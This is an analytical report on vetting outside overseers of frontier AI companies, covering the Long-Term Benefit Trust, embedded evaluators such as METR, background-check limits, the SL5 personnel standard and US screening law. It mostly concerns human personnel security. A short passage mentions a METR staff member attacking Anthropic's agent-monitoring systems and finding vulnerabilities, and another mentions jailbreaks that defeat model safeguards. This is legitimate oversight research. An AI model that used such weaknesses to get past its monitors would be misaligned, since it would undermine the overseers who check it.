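# Vetting the Outside Overseers of Frontier AI Companies: Background Checks, Foreign Influence and Conflicts of Interest

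## Who are the outside overseers, and what would they be shown?

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, keep much of what they learn about those models private. Some of it would help criminals get round safeguards, and some would help competitors catch up. The companies have also promised to let people they do not employ check their safety decisions, which requires showing those people some of the information behind them. An outside overseer is a person who reviews or supervises an AI company's safety decisions without being its employee. Vetting is the process of checking such a person before and during their access to information. It includes background checks, which gather and verify facts about the person's identity, history, finances and conduct; screening for ties through which a foreign state could pressure, pay or direct the person; and tests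 for conflicts of interest, which are financial, professional or personal ties that could bias the person's judgement or use of information.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The first team had started by mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Published rules for such evaluators cover conflicts of interest in some detail but barely address background checks, which companies and standards-writers discuss mostly for employees.

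### Trustees, directors, advisers and reviewers

Anthropic has the most formal body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Its members have no financial stake in the company and advise the board and management on risk. They also elect and remove a majority of the board's directors through a special class of share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

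The current trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and has a background in global health; Richard Fontaine, whose background is in national security; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, whom Anthropic introduced as the newest member. Anthropic's founding account of the trust described five seats and one-year terms. The company's board picked the first trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Since then, sitting trustees have chosen new ones in consultation with the company, according to the announcement of Cuéllar's appointment (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic wrote that it had looked for "strong character" in the first trustees, but did not mention a background check. There may be further rules, because loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust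 agreement was not public as of October 2026.

Outside directors sit on a company's board without working for the company. According to loops, as of early October the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan to Anthropic's board, and a fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. OpenAI gives some of its outside directors a narrower job on its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of a model. In September 2024 it chose Zico Kolter to lead the committee. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had joined the board the month before.

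Advisers are harder to trace, because a company can consult them without giving them a vote or asking them for a public verdict. Under its safety policy, Anthropic usually seeks comments on drafts of its risk assessments from "trusted external parties with relevant expertise". The policy doesn't name these parties or set conditions for choosing them, so advisers have fewer published rules than any other group of overseers.

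External reviewers and evaluators are the fastest-growing group. Anthropic works with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were embedded at Anthropic, working on company equipment in company offices. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but judged that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models'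 raw written reasoning.

An important difference for vetting is that trustees and directors join as individuals, usually with long public records, whereas evaluators work for another organisation, which may have run its own checks on them before the AI company asks for any.

### What Anthropic's policy lets them see

Anthropic's terms of access are the easiest to follow. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy's central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe, what protections the company has in place and how much risk remains.

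Once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, have approved a Risk Report, they must promptly send the board and the LTBT their decision, the report and the internal feedback on it. Anthropic also regularly briefs the trustees on model training, capability evaluations, mitigations and risk analyses, a duty it made formal in April (Anthropic 2026). If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report. The trustees therefore need enough detail to find flaws in that argument.

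External reviewers receive a private version of the report within a week of the board and the trustees receiving it, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic may split the report among several reviewers by expertise, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. The policy requires this review only when a report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits something important to judging the risk. The trustees can also ask for a review at any time, and they approve the choice of reviewers.

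Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons that include legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy, though it must disclose that each redaction exists. It may redact the reviewers' version only where the law forbids sharing the material, or where sharing it would forfeit a legal right, such as the right to treat information as confidential. A footnote rules out redacting material from reviewers merely because it is sensitive or to lower the risk of a leak. Anthropic has therefore given up the most obvious way to protect secrets from reviewers, and must rely on who the reviewers are, how they handle the material and what they have promised.

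That promise is fairly narrow. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information, such as intellectual property, national security matters or a model's architecture, cost or size. They may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They must also give an opinion on the public redactions without revealing the redacted material.

In practice, reviewers have seen more than the report. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic gave METR the private version of its August 2026 report, "along with extensive other non-public data", for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning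 threshold.

Embedded evaluators see even more, since they can watch models in training and talk to staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they are needed because tests on a finished model, shortly before release, miss dangers that arise while the company is already using the model internally. Apollo sells such work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is sound. How much an embedded evaluator should see remains an open question. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for it.

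### How much leak risk do a few reviewers add?

Anthropic commits to sharing the fully unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 of its own employees, so six outside evaluators would add at most 3 per cent to the number of readers.

Suppose each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of leaking the report in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then 18.1 per cent with 200 readers and 18.6 per cent with 206. To double the expected number of leaks, the six extra readers would each have to be about 33 times as likely to leak as the average employee on the list.

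So headcount alone is a weak reason for keeping reviewers out, but the calculation wrongly treats readers as interchangeable. An intelligence service looks for the easiest person to reach. A reviewing organisation may also hold material from several developers at once, as METR did in early 2026, which makes it a more valuable target than an ordinary employee of one developer. It may keep that material on its own systems, too. METR (2026) reported two near-misses on its systems this year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models. In May, attackers probed its infrastructure and tried, without success, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information got out either time. The embedded team now uses company laptops and offices, which should remove some of this exposure.

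Anthropic itself treats wider access to the unredacted report as a risk. Until July 2026, its policy was to share the report with all staff who held regular clearance, an internal access level. It then lowered the requirement to at least 200 people, because some information that mattered to the risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely, especially in a growing company.

### Conclusion, evidence and method

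The harm a leak could do depends on what leaks. A sensitive finding is a non-public result about a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour or the company's safeguards that could cause harm if it got out. Such a finding usually has three layers: the conclusion, the supporting evidence and the method. In a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the conclusion is whether it can. The evidence is the scores, transcripts and expert gradings. The method is the prompts, tools and steps that drew out the dangerous answer, and anyone who has them could draw it out again.

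Conclusions are often safe to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with its main conclusions about risk intact, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, was therefore right to report that the company has no veto over the evaluators' conclusions, and EconoTimes was also right to stress its power to require redactions, which in this case applied to the evidence.

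However, an overseer, such as a trustee, who sees only a report's conclusion has little basis for challenging it. When METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, it agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. The report relied on a staff survey that METR faulted for its sample size and framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but that evidence from elsewhere persuaded it.

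The method is the layer that overseers can most often do without. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rank the information an auditor might want by how dangerous it is to share. Organisation charts and policies carry little risk, written procedures carry more, interviews and incident records carry more still, and model weights, logs and evaluation artefacts carry the most. They also describe ways to limit exposure. METR once assessed OpenAI's procedure for testing an open model for dangerous fine-tuning by reading about it, without using the model's weights. Apollo examined the private reasoning of two OpenAI models under limits on time and volume.

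It seems fairly natural to match vetting to the layer an overseer sees, though Anthropic's policy sets one standard for reviewers whichever section they read. If overseers see a conclusion, the main worry is that one of them would distort it or profit from it. Evidence about how a company trains its models is most valuable to rivals, so vetting for access to it should examine ties to rivals most closely. As few people as possible should see a method that would let someone reproduce a weapon or defeat a safeguard, and the company should run every check on them that it lawfully can.

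Some reviewers will know a sensitive method no matter what the company redacts, because they discovered it themselves. METR lists among its 2026 projects one in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Reviewers who do this kind of work have to be vetted before they start.

An opposing view is that companies should keep less information secret instead of vetting more people to see it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque expert judgement. This argument is persuasive for much of the evidence layer, since a company does not need to vet anyone to see the results it publishes, but the argument does not help with methods.

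### Three separate questions

Vetting has to establish whether a person is reliable, whether a foreign state could use them, and whether they have a stake in what they conclude. A company can easily merge these questions into "can we trust them?", and it will then probably check one and assume the answers to the others.

Reliability means honesty, discretion and care with documents and devices. Past conduct is the best guide to it, and references and records can show some of that conduct.

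A foreign state may be able to pressure a reliable person who has done nothing wrong, by threatening relatives who live under its control or withdrawing research funding. AI companies have not fully solved this problem for their own staff. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded insiders compromised by a state from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard has to withstand. The standard applies to models that could help someone make basic chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reasoned that someone planning a mass attack was more likely to use a jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, than a stolen copy of the model. That reasoning does not apply to a document describing the jailbreak, because the document itself could help the attacker.

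Conflicts of interest are a separate problem from leaks and foreign influence, because they can distort an overseer's judgement even if no secret gets out. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards of financial auditing. Whether or not that is too strict, a clean background check would not answer the objection. Anthropic's policy does bar reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its people.

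A confidentiality agreement, the usual safeguard when a company shows an outsider something private, does not solve the problems of carelessness, foreign pressure or conflicts of interest. The outsider promises not to disclose what they see, and the company can sue if they do. Careless people sign as readily as careful ones, so the company can't use a signature to tell them apart. Someone whom a foreign service is paying or threatening will weigh the risk of a lawsuit against that pressure, and may be beyond a court's reach by the time the leak is discovered. A reviewer who softens a criticism to spare a friend but keeps every secret has not breached the agreement. Damages also cannot make a method secret again once it has spread.

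The agreement still defines what is confidential and gives the company a remedy against people who have something to lose. But organisations that handle this material professionally also take other precautions. METR runs background and reference checks when it hires, and drills new staff with mock questioning on sensitive subjects (METR, 2026). It sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and for non-public models, only the researchers on a given evaluation can see what the model writes.

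## What can a private background check find out?

When METR checks the people it hires, it can confirm much of what they say about their past and find problems that a court, lender or regulator recorded, but it can't find much that nobody recorded. An AI company checking a trustee or reviewer would face the same limits, because it has no power to open police or intelligence files or to make anyone answer its questions.

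Firms that screen employees and senior executives follow a fairly standard sequence of steps, which an AI company could also use to screen overseers.

### Checking what the person claims

The check starts with a form on which the person consents to the search, as the law often requires, and lists their past names, addresses, jobs and qualifications. The screener uses these answers to decide where to search. If someone leaves out two years in another state, the screener won't know to search that state's courts unless a credit bureau's address history shows the person lived there. The SF-86, the US government's form for security clearances, also relies on the applicant's honesty, but lying on it is a federal crime, while someone who lies on a private form usually risks only the position.

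To confirm identity, the screener compares a passport or driving licence with the person's face and looks for the same name, birth date and identity number in commercial databases. This works better against invented identities than stolen ones. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, hired a software engineer who had passed a background check and four video interviews. The engineer was a North Korean using a stolen American identity, which passed the check because it belonged to a real person. KnowBe4 found out only after the engineer's new laptop began loading malware.

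Anthropic expects the same kind of attempt. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which the company warned that people seeking jobs under false identities had already targeted it and would continue to do so. Impersonation is unlikely with someone as well known as Ben Bernanke, but it is a greater risk with a junior evaluator whom nobody at the AI company has met. Meeting that person face to face and checking their documents is an easy precaution.

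The screener next checks education and employment. Many American universities confirm degrees through a shared service, the National Student Clearinghouse, and the screener can write to the registrar at others. Many former employers confirm only job titles and dates because they fear lawsuits, so a check may show that someone worked at a laboratory for three years but not that the laboratory forced them out for taking files home. Most errors at this step have ordinary causes, such as a changed surname or an employer that has closed, and a phone call often settles them.

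### Searching the records

Private companies have no complete national database of American criminal records to search. Screening firms buy court and prison data in bulk and also search court records in the places where the person has lived. These searches miss sealed and expunged cases, many foreign ones, and any conduct that never led to a charge. Bulk data also become outdated, so a charge that prosecutors dropped may still look open.

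Mistaken identity is the other main source of error. Suppose that 40,000 living Americans share a name (an invented figure), with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years. About 500 of them would have been born each year, and one or two on each day. A search on the name alone would be useless, and even a match on name and full birth date could easily be the wrong person. Some courts make this worse by leaving birth dates out of their public indexes.

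*The problem with criminal records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024) compared private background checks on 101 people in New Jersey with the state's own records. In reports from a regulated screening service, 60 per cent of the people had at least one false positive, meaning an entry that the state's record did not support, and 90 per cent had at least one false negative, meaning an omission. For unregulated searches, the figures were 50 and 92 per cent. The participants had criminal records, which gave the screeners more chances to make mistakes, so the false-positive figure is probably much too high for a typical trustee. The false negatives are more worrying for security, because if an overseer does have a record, a private report will probably leave out at least part of it.

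A credit report covers loans, missed payments and debts in collection, and court records add bankruptcies. Screeners look at these because someone in serious debt may be easier to bribe. In a study published in 2013, the Federal Trade Commission asked 1,001 American consumers to review their credit reports. About a quarter found an error that might matter, and about a fifth got at least one report corrected after disputing it. Some errors occur because bureaus mix up the files of people with similar names. Credit reports leave out gambling losses, most debts to friends and most loans from abroad. They also leave out investments, which are probably more important than missed payments for a wealthy trustee.

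Sanctions lists name people and organisations with whom a government restricts dealings. They are easy to search, but a matching name may belong to someone else. TransUnion, a credit bureau, used to compare only first and last names with the US Treasury's list. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because TransUnion had flagged him as a possible match, and the lawsuit that followed covered 8,185 people whose files carried similar alerts. A careful screener would compare birth dates and nationalities before telling anyone about a match. The larger weakness is that a government can list only people it already knows about and wants to name, so a competent undercover agent would not be on the list.

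Company registers can show directorships that a person forgot or chose not to mention, but their quality varies a lot. Britain's Companies House began requiring directors to verify their identity only in November 2025, so older entries may contain false names or list one person as several people. In Delaware, where many American companies register, the founding document of a limited liability company need not name its owners, so a search there could miss an overseer's consulting firm.

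Civil lawsuits can reveal broken confidentiality agreements, fraud claims and disputes with former employers, which bear more directly on an overseer's reliability than most criminal records do. The screener has to search federal and state courts separately, and can't see private arbitration or the terms of a confidential settlement. A complaint gives only one side's account. A researcher whose former employer sued over a move to a rival may have done nothing wrong, so someone has to read the court record through to the outcome.

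Published work is perhaps the best source on academics and evaluators. Papers list co-authors, employers and often funders, which gives a screener leads on foreign ties and conflicts of interest. Talks and social media posts show what the person has said about the company. But automated profiles sometimes merge researchers who share a name, and a paid consulting job that produced no paper won't appear in the publication record. A company that reads ten years of a reviewer's posts could also be tempted to treat harsh criticism of its safety record as a sign of unreliability, even though criticism is part of what it wants from the reviewer.

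### Asking people who know

Interviews can reveal some of what the records miss. A former colleague may know that someone talks too freely after a drink or leaves documents on trains. Referees chosen by the person being vetted will mostly be kind, so a good interviewer asks each of them for the names of others.

It is uncertain how much reference checks help. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in a review of hiring methods, put the correlation between reference checks and later job performance at 0.26, which means references accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. Leaking is much rarer than poor work and harder to study, so nobody should expect references to predict it better. Referees can also be wrong or hold a grudge. If a remark could disqualify someone, the interviewer should look for a second source and let the person respond.

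The screener can also interview the overseer. This is the only step that can reveal a private matter nobody else will discuss, but it works only if the overseer is candid.

### What a check on Larry Summers could have shown

Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard, joined OpenAI's board in November 2023 as part of the deal that brought Sam Altman back as chief executive. On 12 November 2025, a House of Representatives committee released thousands of pages from the estate of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. They included years of friendly emails between Epstein and Summers, which continued until July 2019, just before Epstein was arrested on sex-trafficking charges. In some, Summers asked for advice about pursuing a woman. Summers said he was deeply ashamed, and he resigned from OpenAI's board on 19 November.

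Searches of criminal, credit and sanctions records in 2023 would have been poorly suited to finding this friendship, and a news search would have worked much better. In May 2023, six months before the appointment, The Wall Street Journal reported that Epstein had planned more than a dozen meetings with Summers years after Epstein's 2008 conviction. It also reported that Summers had asked Epstein to help raise money for a poetry project run by Summers's wife. The association was therefore public when OpenAI appointed Summers, although its tone and full extent were not. Epstein's estate held the emails, and no private screener could have read them.

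An interviewer who had seen the newspaper report could have asked Summers when the contact ended and whether any correspondence would embarrass him or the company if it came out, though he might not have answered fully. OpenAI had little time for any checks, because the deal came together within a week of Altman's firing.

The emails stopped four years before Summers joined OpenAI, so they are no evidence of how he handled its secrets. They bear on his judgement and on the company's reputation. They would also have mattered for security, since anyone who holds embarrassing emails can threaten to release them. A company has to decide in advance whether it is vetting for judgement, reputation and security. Otherwise an adjudicator, who decides on access once the facts are gathered, could reasonably call the same newspaper report either disqualifying or irrelevant.

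### People change after the check

Even a perfect check describes a person only as they were when the screener finished it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that most known human insiders, meaning trusted people who misuse their access, became active only after joining the organisation, and that fewer were infiltrators who arrived with hostile plans. The real share of infiltrators could be higher, since a trained infiltrator is presumably harder to catch than a resentful employee. Martin and Mercer also warn that many established practices in personnel security rest on limited evidence. Still, if most cases begin after the person has joined, a company that checks only once is misdirecting its effort.

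In October 2026, US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to hire Alfozan for a new AI business, and the two were often in touch. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If these allegations are true, a background check at hiring might have found nothing, but a duty to report job offers or a review of unusual searches might have exposed the risk. Researchers quoted by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* concluded that companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

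Companies repeat checks at intervals, or subscribe to services that alert them to new court records. Rescreening misses the same kinds of things as the first check, as well as anything that begins and ends between two checks without leaving a record.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has tried to turn these steps into a scheme for AI companies. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, meaning protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The term comes from a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 as a preliminary draft, version 0.1, adds AI-specific requirements to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. The acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors,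 but this does not commit either company to anything.

Under the draft, a company assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL), based on how much access the job gives to the most capable models and the infrastructure that protects them. The levels range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The company reviews each position's level every year and whenever the job changes significantly.

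People at every level complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's. The company checks their answers against sources that a private body may lawfully use. Later checks and duties are more extensive at higher levels.

| Level | Checks | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Private SF-86; rescreening every 18 months | Standard confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
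| SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on secondary employment |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86; verified interviews with the person and referees | Adds notice of travel and acceptance that some actions need two people's approval |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4; rescreening every 13 months | Adds special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

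The company also rescreens anyone who moves to a job with a higher level, or whose monitoring raises a concern. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lowest level to close observation of how people use restricted systems at the highest. People re-sign their access agreements at least once a year. A company may let someone start work before their vetting is finished if it adds other safeguards in the meantime.

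The rescreening intervals differ less than they seem to. If nothing else caught it, a conviction at a random point between two rounds of screening would go unnoticed for nine months on average at SenL-1 and six and a half months at SenL-5. Most of the extra protection at SenL-5 must therefore come from interviews, monitoring and the rule that two people act together.

The task force's separate SenL Framework document, from November 2025, defines each tier and sets out the vetting procedures and adjudication criteria. Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance programme, but leave open whether it is strong enough against states. They also list unsolved practical problems, such as how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether companies in California and Illinois, where privacy rules are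 strict, can monitor staff as closely as the draft proposes.

The scheme is still changing. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists an update dated 4 June 2026, still numbered 0.1. The online text with that date appears to be a contributor's working copy, so it may not be the task force's settled position. In that text, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* no longer mentions the Private SF-86. It describes vetting at the highest tiers as an active area of research and offers two routes, a formal partnership with government or the SenL scheme. The overview in the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* still includes interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5. A company that copied the March draft word for word would be adopting rules that the task force may soon revise.

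### Would the scheme fit a part-time overseer?

Thiergart and colleagues mainly address a company's own workforce, but some of their recommendations cover outsiders. For example, they assign Sensitivity Levels to outside developers who work on critical hardware. They also let people without SenL-5 into the most secure areas if a SenL-5 holder escorts them the whole time and the company logs what they do. A visiting evaluator could work that way for a day or two, but it would be a poor arrangement for an embedded team, because the company would have someone standing beside the people inspecting it.

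The first difficulty is choosing a level. The draft ties levels to models and infrastructure, and a trustee may never work with either. A trustee who reads an unredacted Risk Report could therefore be placed at SenL-1, with staff whose most sensitive access is a company email account, even though the report may describe weaknesses in the company's safeguards. For overseers, the level would have to depend on the layer of information they see, perhaps with the SenL-1 checks for those who see only conclusions and the SenL-4 interviews for those who also see methods.

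The limits on secondary employment, which begin at SenL-3, are harder to adapt to overseers. A company can refuse to let an engineer take a second job, but an overseer usually has a main job elsewhere. Zico Kolter has a university post as well as his role on OpenAI's safety committee, and METR's embedded evaluators work for METR. A strict limit would force such people to give up either their main job or their oversight role. Those who could most easily accept it would be retired or would depend on the company for their income, which a company should want to avoid in an overseer.

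A looser rule could work, under which the overseer would declare every other role at the start, report new ones before accepting them, and not work for any employer on a short list fixed in advance. The company should probably not be able to approve or refuse each outside job, since it could then punish a critical overseer by blocking their other work.

Reporting foreign contacts raises a similar problem of scale. An engineer may have a few to report each year, but a trustee who works in global health or foreign policy may meet foreign officials every week. If trustees had to report every meeting, a contact that mattered would be hard to find among the routine ones. It would be more sensible to ask them to report unusual contacts, such as an offer of money or a question about the AI company's private work.

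If METR's evaluators write their criticism on Anthropic's laptops, and Anthropic monitors those laptops for leaks, it may also see the criticism before METR has finished it. The company could limit automatic monitoring to copying and unusual access, and have someone outside the teams under review look at any alerts. The SenL-5 restrictions that apply after someone leaves would also hurt evaluators, because METR works with several developers and its staff need to be able to move from one to the next.

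The timing of checks is easier to fix. Anthropic's founding account of its trust described one-year terms, which end before even the 13-month rescreening is due, and an outside reviewer may have only 30 days to comment on a Risk Report. Companies could recheck trustees at each reappointment and reviewers at each new engagement, with a short form on what has changed since the last check.

### What companies say about their own staff

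AI companies have been tightening their screening, though most of the public evidence is second-hand. In June 2024, PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* relayed a Financial Times report that Google and OpenAI were screening employees and potential hires more closely. A year later, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed another Financial Times report that OpenAI had strengthened its staff vetting again. Neither article specified which records the companies searched or how many people they turned away.

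By November 2026 the companies were also hiring specialists. Constantin reported that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and that it described its personnel vetting as strict. OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and a veteran of nearly 24 years at the FBI had led its corporate security since August 2025. People with that background know how governments run checks, but hiring them does not give a company access to government databases.

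Privacy notices are more direct evidence, because companies use them to tell people what data they collect. Anthropic's *Employee Candidate Privacy Notice* (2025), for people in Britain and the European Union, lists background check information among the details the company uses to process and assess applicants. It covers applicants, executives, employees, interns, contractors, consultants and agency staff. Some paid advisers would presumably count as consultants, but the list doesn't mention trustees, outside directors or external reviewers. A privacy notice also shows only that a company may hold such data, not that it checks everyone.

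In April 2026, US senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, asking, among other things, how they currently vet personnel. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported a deadline of 20 May for replies. The senators were concerned about employees with ties to China, so a company could answer every question in full without mentioning its outside overseers.

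Regular publication would be more useful than letters. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers' risk reports include a summary of background checks for high-risk roles, along with cases in which employees or contractors broke security rules. Without revealing anything useful to a spy, a company could add a few lines on which checks it runs on trustees and reviewers, and whether it accepts checks an evaluator's employer has already run. At present, personnel vetting gets less attention than technical defences. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work. Vetting adapted to sensitive AI access was on the agenda but not among the ten areas they rated most important.

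Anthropic's statement about strict vetting concerns its personnel, and neither it nor the privacy notices commit the company to checking a trustee or a METR evaluator. METR's own hiring checks may partly cover its staff. A trustee or an independent academic has no such intermediary employer to check them, so the AI company would have to arrange the check itself or rely on reputation.

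## What does the law allow when the person is not an employee?

Most American screening law protects employees and job applicants, and an outside overseer is usually neither. A company vetting a trustee must therefore check whether each rule covers the role, and whether it still applies if the company runs the search itself. European and British data protection law depends more on the type of information, so it protects a trustee and an engineer in much the same way. A company would usually do best to give overseers the same notice, consent form and chance to reply that it gives employees. This takes little effort, and arguing afterwards that the law didn't apply can leave the company worse off.

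### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law, applies when a company buys a report on someone's credit, character, reputation or way of life from a consumer reporting agency, meaning a business that regularly compiles such information for others. In a 2011 summary of the act, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff said these agencies include services that check degrees and references, and private investigators who collect court records for employers. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), by the law firm Seyfarth, explains that the act does not cover a company that does all its own searching.

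If the report is for "employment purposes", the company must tell the person about it in a separate document and get their written permission. Before rejecting them because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights.

The act defines employment purposes as evaluating someone for "employment, promotion, reassignment or retention as an employee", and lawyers disagree about how much of that list "as an employee" limits. The FTC staff letter *Section 603(h) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (1998) took the broad view that a haulage company must follow the employment rules even if its drivers are independent contractors who own their vehicles. Staff relied on *Hoke v. Retail Credit Corporation*, a 1975 case about a report on a doctor who had applied to a Texas board for a medical licence. The doctor would never have worked for the board, but the appeals court still found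 an employment purpose because it read "as an employee" as limiting only "retention".

The 2011 summary extended this view to nonprofits staffed by volunteers, the closest comparison to an unpaid trustee. This extension is probably the weakest part of the FTC staff's position, because the court in *Hoke* had tied the disputed words to activities that produce income. The letter was also an informal opinion, which does not bind even the Commission.

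Several federal district courts have disagreed with the FTC's staff since 2012. Judges in Wisconsin, Ohio, Iowa and Georgia gave "employee" its ordinary legal meaning, which excludes independent contractors. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Another Court Rules Independent Contractor Not an Employee Under FCRA* (2019) describes the Georgia case. John Walker had signed a contractor agreement to work as an estate agent, and the company withdrew its offer, allegedly after seeing his background check.

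Federal judges in California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, have been more open to the broad view. Farella Braun + Martel's *Are You Background Checking Your Contractors?* cites two 2014 decisions. One applied the notice rules to companies that were not employers, and the other treated the question as undecided. The firm also lists board members among the people whose legal status is unsettled.

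The ordinary legal test of employment depends heavily on how much the company controls the person's work. Management is not supposed to control a trustee's work at all. That independence makes trustees useful, but under the narrow view it also deprives them of their rights over the report. A METR evaluator is an employee of METR, not of the AI company.

A company that adopted the narrow view could skip the paperwork, but it would need another legal ground for buying the report. FTC staff warned in the 1998 letter that a company without an employment purpose would apparently have no right to a report unless the person had authorised it in writing. In the Iowa case, the company had allegedly certified to the reporting agency that it wanted reports only for employment purposes, then argued in court that the person was a contractor. According to the law firm Littler, the judge let the contractor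 pursue a claim that the company had obtained the report for a purpose it never certified.

The human resources association SHRM reported in 2019 that experts recommended a hybrid approach, in which the company requests the report on the person's written instructions, which the act accepts as a separate ground, and still lets them see and dispute it before a final decision. One lawyer warned that treating contractors like employees could help them argue that they are employees. That would be especially awkward with a trustee, whose independence the company advertises, so the form should state the trustee's actual role.

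AI companies may also want to have a model assemble the file from public sources. The federal act probably does not apply if they use their own model and staff, but it might if they buy the profile from a vendor. Job applicants are suing the hiring platform Eightfold AI, alleging that it compiled their social media profiles, location data and online activity without proper disclosure or consent, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Federal guidance from 2024 favoured applying the act to information gathered by third parties, but the Trump administration withdrew that guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw noted.

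### California's stricter law

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act defines an "investigative" report more broadly than federal law does. Federal law uses the term only for reports that draw on interviews with people who know the subject. California's Civil Code section 1786.2 applies it to information about character, reputation or way of life that an agency obtains "through any means", so an ordinary search of court records can qualify.

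Section 1786.16 of the California Civil Code requires the company to give the person a disclosure in a document that contains nothing else. It must name the agency and describe the nature and scope of the investigation. The person must authorise the report in writing and can tick a box to receive a copy, which the company must send within three business days of getting the report. The act also bars agencies from reporting most convictions more than seven years old.

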